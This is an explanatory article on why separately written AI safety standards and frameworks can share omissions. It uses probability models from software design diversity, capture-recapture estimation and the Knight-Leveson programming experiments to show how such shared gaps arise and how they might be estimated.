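# Shared blind spots in separately developed AI safety standards

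## What AI safety standards are and what it means for them to share an omission

AI safety standards are rules for building, testing and running artificial intelligence in ways that limit the harm it causes. Standards committees, governments and AI companies write them, mostly separately. A formal standard is a document approved by a recognized standards body, but laws, codes of practice, guidelines and companies' own policies serve a similar purpose. The word *instrument* covers any document that sets expectations for AI safety, including all of these.

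Having several instruments can help because legislators in Sacramento might catch a danger that a committee in Geneva overlooks. This works only if the two groups overlook different things, which separate development (writing by different groups without coordination) does not guarantee. People who have never met can make the same mistake because they trained in the same field, read the same earlier documents or had the same narrow assignment.

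### The main kinds of instrument in late 2026

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to manage its AI work. Organizations of any size that provide or use AI can apply it, according to the scope text in Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). The "EN" marks a European edition, dated March 2026. BSI, the British standards body, reports no technical differences from the 2023 text in its catalogue entry for the UK version, *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), so the 2023 and 2026 editions count as one standard when measuring how many groups have thought about AI safety.

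The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, relies on standards for much of its technical detail. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards committees, for standards on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One standard, EN 18286, is now ready. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert it took legal effect on 14 October 2026. The standard on risk management was still a draft when Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed the committees' work.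 Partly because the standards were late, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI embedded in regulated products, August 2028.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the best-known general guideline in the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in 2023. It is voluntary, applies to any sector and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change.

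Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. Signatories must write a safety framework and, before placing a model on the market, identify its systemic risks, analyze them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce those that are not. Authorities began enforcing the AI Act, the law underlying the Code, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

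Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 into law on 29 September 2025, it took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General can enforce it through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). *SB 53* requires large frontier developers (the biggest companies working on the most capable models) to write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of those models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists transparency reports, the reporting of critical safety incidents and whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions.

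A company safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Both SB 53 and the Code call for one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 and revised since, is an example. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most frameworks began as voluntary promises. Some developers are now required to have one, though they still write the contents themselves.

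### Omissions, blind spots and exclusions

An *omission* is a risk or safeguard that an instrument does not address. An omission need not be a fault, since nobody expects a quality management standard to contain a plan for stopping bioweapons, and a group may leave out a supposed risk that it has good reason to think is trivial.

An omission is a *blind spot* if a standard's authors did not notice it, and an *exclusion* if they made it on purpose and said so in the text. For example, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explicitly covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". A reader who wants rules for a particular product built on a model therefore knows to look elsewhere.

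Many omissions fit neither description, because the drafters knew about the gap but the text doesn't mention it. If NIST carries out its instructions, its revised framework will not mention misinformation, and a new reader may have no way to tell that someone ordered the deletion. A procedure available to the European committees could have the same effect. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a fast track in which a draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. A reviewer could point out a missing risk, the committee could agree, and the standard could still be published without it.

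A missing topic is not enough to show a blind spot. That also requires evidence of what the writers knew, such as drafts, comments or minutes. *Shared omission* is a more modest term for an omission that several instruments have in common, whether or not their writers noticed it. Researchers can find one by reading the published texts.

Leaving a topic out is harmless when somebody else covers it. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that sets no expectations, illustrates this. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They noted that the 2025 edition had also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and they described the new edition as a complement to assessments with broader concerns, including one by a United Nations panel. But if every group leaves the same topic to somebody else,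 the groups share an omission, even if each has stated its own exclusions honestly and clearly.

### Low coverage, overlapping coverage and correlated omissions

Researchers who compare instruments usually score each one against a *yardstick*, a list of risks or criteria. Such a comparison can produce three different findings that are easy to confuse. Low coverage means that an instrument addresses few of the items on the list. Overlapping coverage means that several instruments address the same items. *Correlated omissions* are omissions that coincide across instruments more often than statistically independent omissions would.

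An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference by comparing three pairs of instruments against a list of 100 risks. A pair's *combined coverage* is all the risks on the list that at least one of its instruments addresses.

| Pair | Risks each instrument covers | Risks both cover | Risks both omit | Risks both would omit by chance | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thin instruments | 30 | 9 | 49 | 49 | 51 |
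| Two thorough instruments | 90 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Two thorough instruments with correlated omissions | 90 | 88 | 8 | 1 | 92 |

The thin instruments share 49 omissions, by far the most, even though the two documents are unconnected. Each leaves out 70 of the 100 risks, so chance alone would give 49 shared omissions. The ordinary thorough instruments each cover 90 of the 100 risks, so their overlap on 81 is expected and doesn't suggest copying. Only the last pair needs a special explanation, because its eight shared omissions, though few, are eight times what chance would give.

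For people an AI system might harm, the number of risks that no document covers matters more than the correlation, and the thin pair leaves by far the most risks uncovered. The correlation matters for deciding how to fill the gaps. Another short document by another independent group would probably cover many of the risks the thin pair misses, while a third thorough document written under the same influences might well miss the same eight risks again.

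The list of risks used to compare standards can distort the results. A study cannot record the omission of a risk that is missing from its list, so it can miss a blind spot that the researchers share with the people who wrote the standards. A more detailed list can also inflate the number of shared omissions. If it splits biological weapons into ten entries, two standards that both ignore the subject will share ten omissions, where a coarser list would record one.

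### Defense in depth, and when instruments act as layers

Engineers use the term *defense in depth* for relying on several protections, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The psychologist James Reason illustrated the idea with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice will usually hit solid cheese in the next, but an accident happens when the holes line up. Adding slices therefore helps a good deal if the holes are in different places, and hardly at all if every slice has a hole in the same spot.

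A shared omission in a set of standards resembles a line of matching holes, except that standards are not themselves protections. A developer may guard against a danger that no standard covers, or ignore a requirement that appears in all of them. The coverage of standards shows only what a developer has committed to do or is required to do.

Instruments act as layers when one developer is subject to all of them. Anthropic is close to that position because it has signed the Code, has its own framework, and is the kind of company SB 53 covers. If the Code omitted some danger to the public, the other two might still require Anthropic to deal with it.

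From December 2027, for example, a firm in Germany that sells software for screening job applicants must meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and EN 18286 can help it do so. SB 53 is aimed at frontier developers, and the safety chapter of the Code does not cover AI systems. Those two instruments can help the applicants only if the software runs on a model whose developer falls under them. Otherwise, the applicants depend mainly on the high-risk rules and the standard that supports them, so omissions there matter most.

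Correlated omissions have a different effect where each firm or country relies on a single instrument. Suppose half the firms in an industry follow one of the two thorough instruments in the table and half follow the other. Each firm has ten uncovered risks whether or not the omissions are correlated. But when they are correlated, the same eight risks are uncovered at every firm, so they can affect the entire industry at once, with no group of better-protected firms to learn from.

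In an intermediate case, instruments rely on each other. A developer's framework under SB 53 must describe its approach to incorporating national standards, according to the bill digest at Plural Policy. Signatories of the Code may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions. The link is tighter in European law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard for the AI Act, a provider that follows it receives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it has met the corresponding legal requirements. (The Code gives no such presumption, according to European Parliament Research.) To the extent that following one document counts as satisfying another, what appear to be two layers of safeguards are only one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes some protection against this, since officials review whether a standard accurately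 reflects the Act before they submit it for listing. That review should catch departures from the law, but it is less likely to catch a danger that the law itself omits.

### Four possible causes and the signs that would point to them

If separately written instruments do share omissions more often than chance allows, several explanations are available, and they leave different traces.

Borrowed text is the easiest to detect, because it leaves matching wording. NIST, for example, openly adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's recommendation on AI and an ISO/IEC standard. Common definitions are useful, but a group that copies a list of risks also copies whatever the list lacks. A gap has no wording to match, so an investigator has to infer that it was copied by showing that the surrounding passage came from an earlier document with the same gap.

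The people who write the standards may instead share a professional culture, with similar training and similar ideas about what counts as a safety problem, even if the standards have no wording in common. If so, a group that included nurses, trade unionists or human rights lawyers should notice the gap when given the same draft. People outside the European committees have raised similar concerns. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about the diversity of expert profiles on the committee that writes the AI Act standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called in November 2026 for more openness about how these standards are developed. Neither document is evidence that the committee has missed anything.

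A technical framing of risk is another possible cause, though engineers' habits can make it look like the cultural one. Standards have to contain requirements that somebody can check, and CEN-CENELEC says its AI standards are partly meant to help "turn regulation into usable engineering practice". This makes it easier to write about error rates and event logs than about lost dignity or a slow decline in public trust. If the framing is the cause, the missing items should mostly be things that are hard to measure or test. If a mixed group told to write testable requirements leaves out the same items as a group of engineers, the framing is a more likely cause than culture. The framing is not always purely technical, at least in guidelines. NIST's framework describes AI systems as inherently "socio-technical", shaped by human behavior as well as by code.

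Finally, a body may have had no authority to cover the subject. Such limits usually appear in the text as a stated exclusion, as in the Code's sentence about AI systems. If the text has none, the body's instructions may explain the omission. For example, CEN and CENELEC have produced no AI Act standards for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked them for any, so the omission should not be attributed to inattention.

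## Probability models of separate efforts that miss the same things

Two groups that never communicate or copy anything can still leave out the same hazards far more often than they would by chance, simply because some hazards are harder to notice than others. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s because they had a similar problem with computer programs.

Designers of aircraft and nuclear plants needed software that almost never failed. One idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and run all the versions side by side. If each of three versions fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a million. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why designers should not count on this independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson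 soon found in an experiment that separately written versions failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### The Eckhardt-Lee model

Applied to AI safety, the model replaces programs with standards and inputs with hazards. Of all the standards that different groups might have written for the same assignment, let θ(x) be the share that omit hazard x. This is also the chance that a standard picked at random omits it. Later researchers named θ the *difficulty function*. It is near 0 for a hazard that every group thinks of and near 1 for one that almost nobody thinks of.

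Suppose two groups work in complete isolation and each omits a given hazard x with probability θ(x). Their omissions of x are then statistically independent, so the probability that both omit it is θ(x)². Separation can't achieve anything better than this independence for each hazard.

Now pick a hazard at random. Writing E for an average over all hazards, one standard omits it with probability E[θ] and both omit it with probability E[θ²]. Somebody who assumed that the omissions were independent overall would multiply the two single probabilities and get (E[θ])². But the average of the squares is not the square of the average. The gap between them is, by definition, the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from one hazard to another:

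E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only when every hazard is equally difficult. If hazards differ in difficulty, two isolated groups will on average share more omissions than they would if their omissions were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each has an even chance of tails. Both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent, because the coins share the condition even though neither affects the other.

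The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose there are 100 hazards. A standard has a 0.05 chance of omitting each of 80 easy ones and a 0.8 chance of omitting each of 20 hard ones. The average chance of omission is 0.2, so a typical standard omits 20 hazards. The table gives the number of hazards that every standard in a set would omit.

| Standards in the set | Expected if omissions were independent | Expected under the Eckhardt-Lee model |
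|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the 6.6 hazards that all five standards are expected to omit are hard ones. It would take 14 standards to bring the expected number below one, whereas the independence calculation gives three. This happens even though the developers in this example neither copied each other's text nor attended each other's meetings.

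The result can also be stated as a conditional probability. The chance that a standard omits a randomly chosen hazard is 0.2. If one standard omits the hazard, the hazard is probably a hard one, because hard hazards account for 16 of a standard's 20 expected omissions. The chance that a second standard also omits it therefore rises to 0.65.

High omission rates don't by themselves produce this effect. The model reproduces the thin pair of instruments in the earlier table, whose omissions coincided only by chance, if every hazard has a difficulty of 0.7. It reproduces the thorough pair, whose omissions were correlated, if one hazard in eight has a difficulty of 0.8 and the others have a difficulty of zero. A large excess of shared omissions is therefore compatible with complete isolation and is not by itself evidence of copying.

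The independence calculation can be wrong by a much larger factor when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and causes no failures. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the figure under independence. Adding a second program still helps, but it removes only about a third of the failures.

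*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), a forum post on AI safety, argues that strongly correlated layers of defense add little extra protection. This is right in proportional terms, since each further standard in the 100-hazard example soon removes only a fifth of the remaining shared omissions, compared with four fifths under independence. But in absolute terms, a fifth standard adds more when the standards are correlated. It covers about 1.6 hazards that the first four all omit, compared with only 0.13 under independence, where almost nothing would be left to cover. Correlation is a reason to expect less from a set of standards, but it doesn't mean that adding another is a waste of time.

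So far, a hazard has counted as covered if at least one standard names it. Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied a stricter arrangement, in which several versions of a program vote and the majority wins. They considered a hypothetical population of programs in which no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail and the average program fails twice in 10,000 uses. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but 17 under their model. They also found that if most of the population fails on some input, adding voters makes failure on that input more likely.

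A "consensus" list of the hazards that most standards name leaves out most of the hard hazards that make it worth consulting several groups. In the example above, a hard hazard has a 20% chance of appearing in any one standard. Across five standards, it has a 67% chance of appearing in at least one, but only about a 6% chance of appearing in at least three.

### Groups that use different methods

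The assumption that both groups find the same hazards difficult is a harsh one. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each group its own method and so its own difficulty function. If θA(x) is the chance that a standard written by method A omits hazard x, and θB(x) is the same for method B, then

E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

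The covariance is positive if hazards that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the methods are identical, the covariance is the variance of θ, and the equation reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

A negative covariance means that two standards miss fewer hazards in common than they would if their omissions were independent. Suppose half of all hazards are technical and half are social. Method A has an omission rate of 0.4 on technical hazards and 0.1 on social ones, and method B has these rates reversed, so each omits a quarter of hazards on average. The table also includes a much weaker method C, with rates of 0.3 on technical hazards and 0.9 on social ones.

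| Pair of standards | Both omit a technical hazard | Both omit a social hazard | Both omit a random hazard | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.0625 |
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| A and C | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.15 |

Pairing A with B more than halves the shared omissions compared with using A twice. Pairing A with C also leaves fewer shared omissions than independence would predict, because C is weakest where A is strongest, but it leaves more than two standards written by method A. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues warn software managers that a method can be very different and still too poor to be worth including. A low correlation between two standards is therefore not a good sign on its own.

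The review also found no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. It concludes more modestly that two different methods that are equally good on average will usually share fewer failures than one method used twice, even if the covariance remains positive. Choosing the methods well is also hard. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000), a report for the British nuclear industry, still recommends plain separation as the basic step, partly because developers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods in enough detail to match them.

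There is some evidence of complementary methods for finding faults, a task closer to what a standards committee does when it looks for hazards. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, reanalyzed an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained students either to check the code by reading it or to test the program by running it. The psychologists planted eight faults, taken from real ones, in each of two programs, and 27 checkers and 36 testers then looked for them.

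In one program, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the checkers missed, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. The researchers multiplied the miss rates for each fault and calculated that one checker and one tester would both miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent. Two checkers would both miss 25.3%, and two testers would both miss 32.9%.

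The covariance for the other program was slightly positive, with both methods missing 19.9% of faults against 19.4% under independence. One checker and one tester still did better than two checkers, who would both miss 23.5%. Each student used only one method, so the joint figures are calculated rather than observed, and eight faults per program is a small sample. The comparison supports combining methods, but it is much weaker evidence that two methods will miss fewer faults in common than they would under independence.

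### Influences that reach both groups

Both models assume that separate teams work in complete isolation from each other, which is hard to believe of people who write AI standards. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) analyzes what happens when teams are not completely isolated.

The original models can already represent some shared influences. If two organizations hire from similar schools and use the same reference books, their staff may have the same "mental blind spots", as Salako and Strigini call them. The models can represent this by giving the hazards in those blind spots a high difficulty for both groups. The groups can still count as isolated in these models because neither group's work affects the other's.

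Other influences are chance events that affect both groups at once. Suppose a prominent report comes out just before two committees start work, and it is equally likely to discuss a certain hazard or not. Each committee has a 0.1 chance of omitting the hazard if the report discusses it and a 0.7 chance if it doesn't, so each omits it with an overall probability of 0.4. If the omissions were independent, the probability that both committees omit the hazard would be 0.16. The correct figure is 0.25, the average of 0.1² and 0.7². The omissions are correlated even for this one hazard, which cannot happen in the Eckhardt-Lee model.

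Salako and Strigini add a term for this to the Littlewood-Miller equation:

P(both omit) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + C

Here C is the covariance that common influences create on each hazard, averaged over all hazards. In software, C would be positive if a client brought forward the delivery date for both teams, because haste makes every part of the job harder. Standards committees that face the same political deadline are in a similar position.

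Common influences can also help, so complete isolation is not always the best policy. In the example of the report, suppose that a shared briefing cut each committee's chance of omitting the hazard from 0.4 to 0.1. Even if both committees then omitted it on exactly the same occasions, the probability of a joint omission would be 0.1, compared with 0.16 if they had worked independently without the briefing. Salako and Strigini make the same point about corrections to a shared specification, which may spread one team's view of a problem to every team but also remove a cause of error.

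They also note that once the value of an influence is known, one can treat it as a fixed part of the background. For existing standards, the prominent report has already either discussed the hazard or not. If it did not, the hazard had a difficulty of 0.7 for every committee that read the report, and the pattern of omissions looks the same as if the committees had been isolated groups with a similar education. A technical framing of risk would also raise the difficulty of some hazards, and a limit on a body's authority could raise it to 1. Researchers therefore cannot separate these causes by counting shared omissions.

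### Estimating how many hazards no list names

A reader of several standards might hope to estimate how many hazards none of them mentions. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see. They catch n1 animals, mark them, release them, and later catch n2 animals, of which m carry a mark. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population, then m/n2 = n1/N, and the size of the population is

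N = n1·n2/m

The simplest form of *capture-recapture* estimation puts the total number of hazards at n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of two hazard lists and m is the number of hazards on both. If the lists have 40 and 50 entries and share 20, the estimate is 100 hazards. Together the lists contain 70 different hazards, so an estimated 30 are on neither list.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) trace the method's history in software. An early approach planted artificial defects in a program and measured what share of them the testers found, but planted defects tend to be easier to find than natural ones. A later approach treated the defects one tester found as the "marked" ones for a second tester. Stephen Eick and colleagues then applied the idea to inspections, in which several people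 read a design document separately and list its defects. If the estimate suggests that many defects remain, the document should go through another inspection.

Eick's group did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. That check is weak because inspectors who have all overlooked the same defects will find a low estimate plausible.

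The simple formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. When some are harder to find than others, it underestimates how many both lists missed. Suppose there are 50 easy hazards, each of which a list includes with probability 0.8, and 50 hard ones, each included with probability 0.1. On average, two separate lists will have 45 entries each and share 32 easy hazards and half a hard one. The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 hazards in total. The lists together name 57.5, so the formula implies that about 5 remain unseen, when the actual number is about 42.

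The Eckhardt-Lee equation explains the error. Let p be the chance that a list includes a given hazard, which is 1 − θ. With many hazards, the estimate comes out at roughly the true number multiplied by

(E[p])² / ((E[p])² + Var(p))

In the example that factor is 0.62. The more the difficulty varies, the more the two lists overlap, and greater overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many hazards remain unseen. Negative covariance reverses the error. For two lists made by methods A and B from the previous table, the formula would estimate about eight unseen hazards out of 100 when only four are unseen.

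Tests on real inspections point to the first kind of error. Briand and colleagues used data from NASA software professionals who had inspected requirements documents, including a cash machine specification with 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors, when no model was accurate enough. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on past experience.

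Statisticians have developed estimators that allow for differences in difficulty. Briand and colleagues recommend one of these, the jackknife, for groups of at least four inspectors, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations reached the same recommendation. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of hazards found and adds most of the number that appear on only one list, since many one-off discoveries suggest that there are more to come. In the example above, five lists would contain about 70 hazards, and the jackknife estimate would be about 84. This is an improvement, but the estimate still leaves out more than half of the 30 or so unseen hazards.

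Estimators of this kind cannot detect a hazard that has no chance of appearing on any list. Adding a thousand such hazards to the example would not change the length of any list or the overlap between lists. This is a serious limitation for AI standards, because the most concerning omissions are hazards that none of the groups can list because they share a framing or a limit on their authority.

Matching entries across AI standards is also difficult. Two inspectors who point to the same faulty line have found the same defect, but it is much less clear whether "loss of human oversight" in one standard and "uncontrolled autonomous behavior" in another are the same hazard. Stricter matching produces a smaller overlap and a larger estimate, so any estimate from AI standards would depend partly on how strictly the analyst matches entries.

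### Why nobody can observe θ for AI standards

To measure how difficult one input is for programmers, a researcher would need many programs written separately for the same purpose. Littlewood and colleagues point out in the 2001 review that real projects almost never have these. The equivalent for AI standards would be to have a hundred committees write the AI Act's standard on risk management in isolation and count how many leave out a given hazard, which nobody can do. Existing AI standards are even less suitable for this kind of measurement than existing programs, because there are few of them, their authors had different assignments, and some are new editions of others.

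One could instead estimate a hazard's difficulty by counting the existing documents that omit it. If eight out of ten do, the estimate is 0.8. But if several of the ten borrowed from the same source, they amount to fewer than ten independent observations. The estimate also can't explain why these documents share the omission, because it is only a measure of how many do. And no one can count omissions of a hazard that nobody has named.

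The railway experiment may offer a partial solution to the shortage of data. The researchers sorted the 16 planted faults into two broad classes, according to whether they involved a certain way of labelling train routes. Using the average miss rates for each class, they estimated that 18.8% of faults would be missed by both checking and testing, close to the 18.9% estimated from the full data. The averages were less accurate for two applications of the same method, because they ignored differences in difficulty within each class. Researchers might similarly estimate how often standards omit broad classes of hazard, such as those that are hard to measure. The railway result was partly luck, however, because within each class, how hard a fault was to find by one method happened to be almost unrelated to how hard it was to find by the other.

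The models also treat each hazard as either covered or missed, just as a program either fails on an input or does not, but a standard may mention a hazard in an annex and require nothing. The examples here count every hazard equally, while Eckhardt and Lee weight each input by how often it occurs. In the first example, two standards share 13 omissions out of 100 hazards. If each easy hazard caused ten times as many incidents as each hard one, those shared omissions would account for only about 1.8% of incidents. If the hard hazards were more destructive, the count of 13 would understate the problem.

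Finally, the results are averages over all the standards that might have been written, so a particular pair can share far more or far fewer omissions than the average. Analyzing two finished standards does not require knowing θ. The 2001 review shows that the same algebra applies to two known programs. The rate at which both fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which one can calculate from a record of where each fails. A coverage study that scores two standards against a yardstick has such a record. For the correlated pair in the earlier table, the covariance is 0.08 − 0.01, or 0.07, whatever caused it.

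## Experiments with programmers and inspection teams working separately

The Eckhardt-Lee model explains why groups that never meet can still miss the same things, but measuring how often this happens in practice takes experiments. Several researchers have given the same job to many separate teams and compared the results. Most studied programmers, but a few studied people searching a document for faults or an industrial plant for hazards, which is closer to what a standards committee does.

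### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from one specification. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The Virginia students wrote nine programs and the Irvine students wrote 18.

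The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, but let them use any reference books they liked, as separate companies might. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes the researchers wanted to study. They then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests, which they compared to about twenty years of use.

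Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would lead to only about 126 such tests. The difference gives a test statistic of 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one would be expected under independence, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

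About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson describe two of these. In one, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in mathematics, but it gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In the other, more than one programmer omitted a case. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers checked for only one.

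The forgotten angle is the closest thing in the experiment to an omission in a standard. It made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. But a shared fault does not always produce many shared failures. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail.

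Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and all the shared faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis occurred at both universities. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 tests, when about two would be expected if they failed independently. A common education could still have contributed, because all the students who returned a questionnaire had taken university courses in mathematics and computer science.

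Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults either, since they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". They also suggested that testing catches one person's slips more easily than common misconceptions. If the same is true of standards, several rounds of review could reduce the number of omissions but make the remaining ones more alike.

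### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor and proponent of multi-version programming, and some of his former students criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics dismissed the programs as classroom work. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had used students too, and that the UCLA programs with published failure rates were less reliable than their own. They thought professionals' mistakes might even be more alike than students' mistakes, which are probably more random. They had little evidence for this beyond one participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program tended to fail on the same tests as the program of a student who had none.

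Another complaint was that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that both problems were tiny by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. This is a fair reply to UCLA, but it doesn't show that the result holds for large systems. Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion in the original paper to the problem the students programmed.

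The critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same test, even if their wrong answers differed and a voting system could have detected the disagreement and withheld an answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. They also recounted the votes on each output separately, as a critic had suggested, and got identical results. The objection matters less for standards, because comparing two documents that both omit a hazard won't reveal the omission.

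Finally, the critics pointed to the UCLA experiment, where the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. But nobody had tested whether those programs failed independently. Counting identical faults is not a substitute, because many joint failures in the Knight-Leveson programs came from faults that looked unrelated.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a more serious reason for caution. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If it gets one condition wrong, any other true condition masks the mistake, because the alarm sounds anyway. The mistake becomes visible only when all the other conditions are false. If two programs with unrelated mistakes receive the same inputs, both mistakes therefore become visible at the same moments. The launch problem contains many steps like this, and Bishop calculates that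 they could raise joint failures to ten or even a hundred times the rate expected if programs failed independently. He therefore considers the launch problem "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect. The tenfold excess in the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere, although masking can't explain why several people forgot the same angle.

Running several versions still helped a lot. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the data to calculate how often a majority of three programs would fail. On average, a majority would fail 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been more than 600.

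### Later multi-version experiments

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers from four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace program that estimates a vehicle's acceleration even when some of its sensors have failed. In more than 900,000 tests, as many as eight versions failed on the same test. Knight and Leveson wrote in their reply that this experiment confirmed their result. Knight co-wrote the 1991 paper, so the confirmation was not entirely separate, although John Kelly, one of the critics, was also a co-author. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculated that three of the NASA programs, taking a majority vote, would fail between 2 and 64 times less often than a single one, depending on the state of the sensors.

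Thirty-four student teams in Hong Kong each programmed the same application in 2002. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that only four of the programs failed in a final run of 100,000 tests. Two programs failed together on 57 tests. Their individual failure rates imply about 63 shared failures if the programs failed independently.

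The total looks like independence, but pairs of programs differed widely. One pair failed together 25 times, when chance would give about eight, while another never did, when chance would give about 17. All 57 joint failures involved the same badly written program, whose programmers had typed in some results for particular test data instead of calculating them. Still, the experiment shows that strong dependence is not inevitable. Cai and colleagues credit a more mature specification, better training and stricter procedures.

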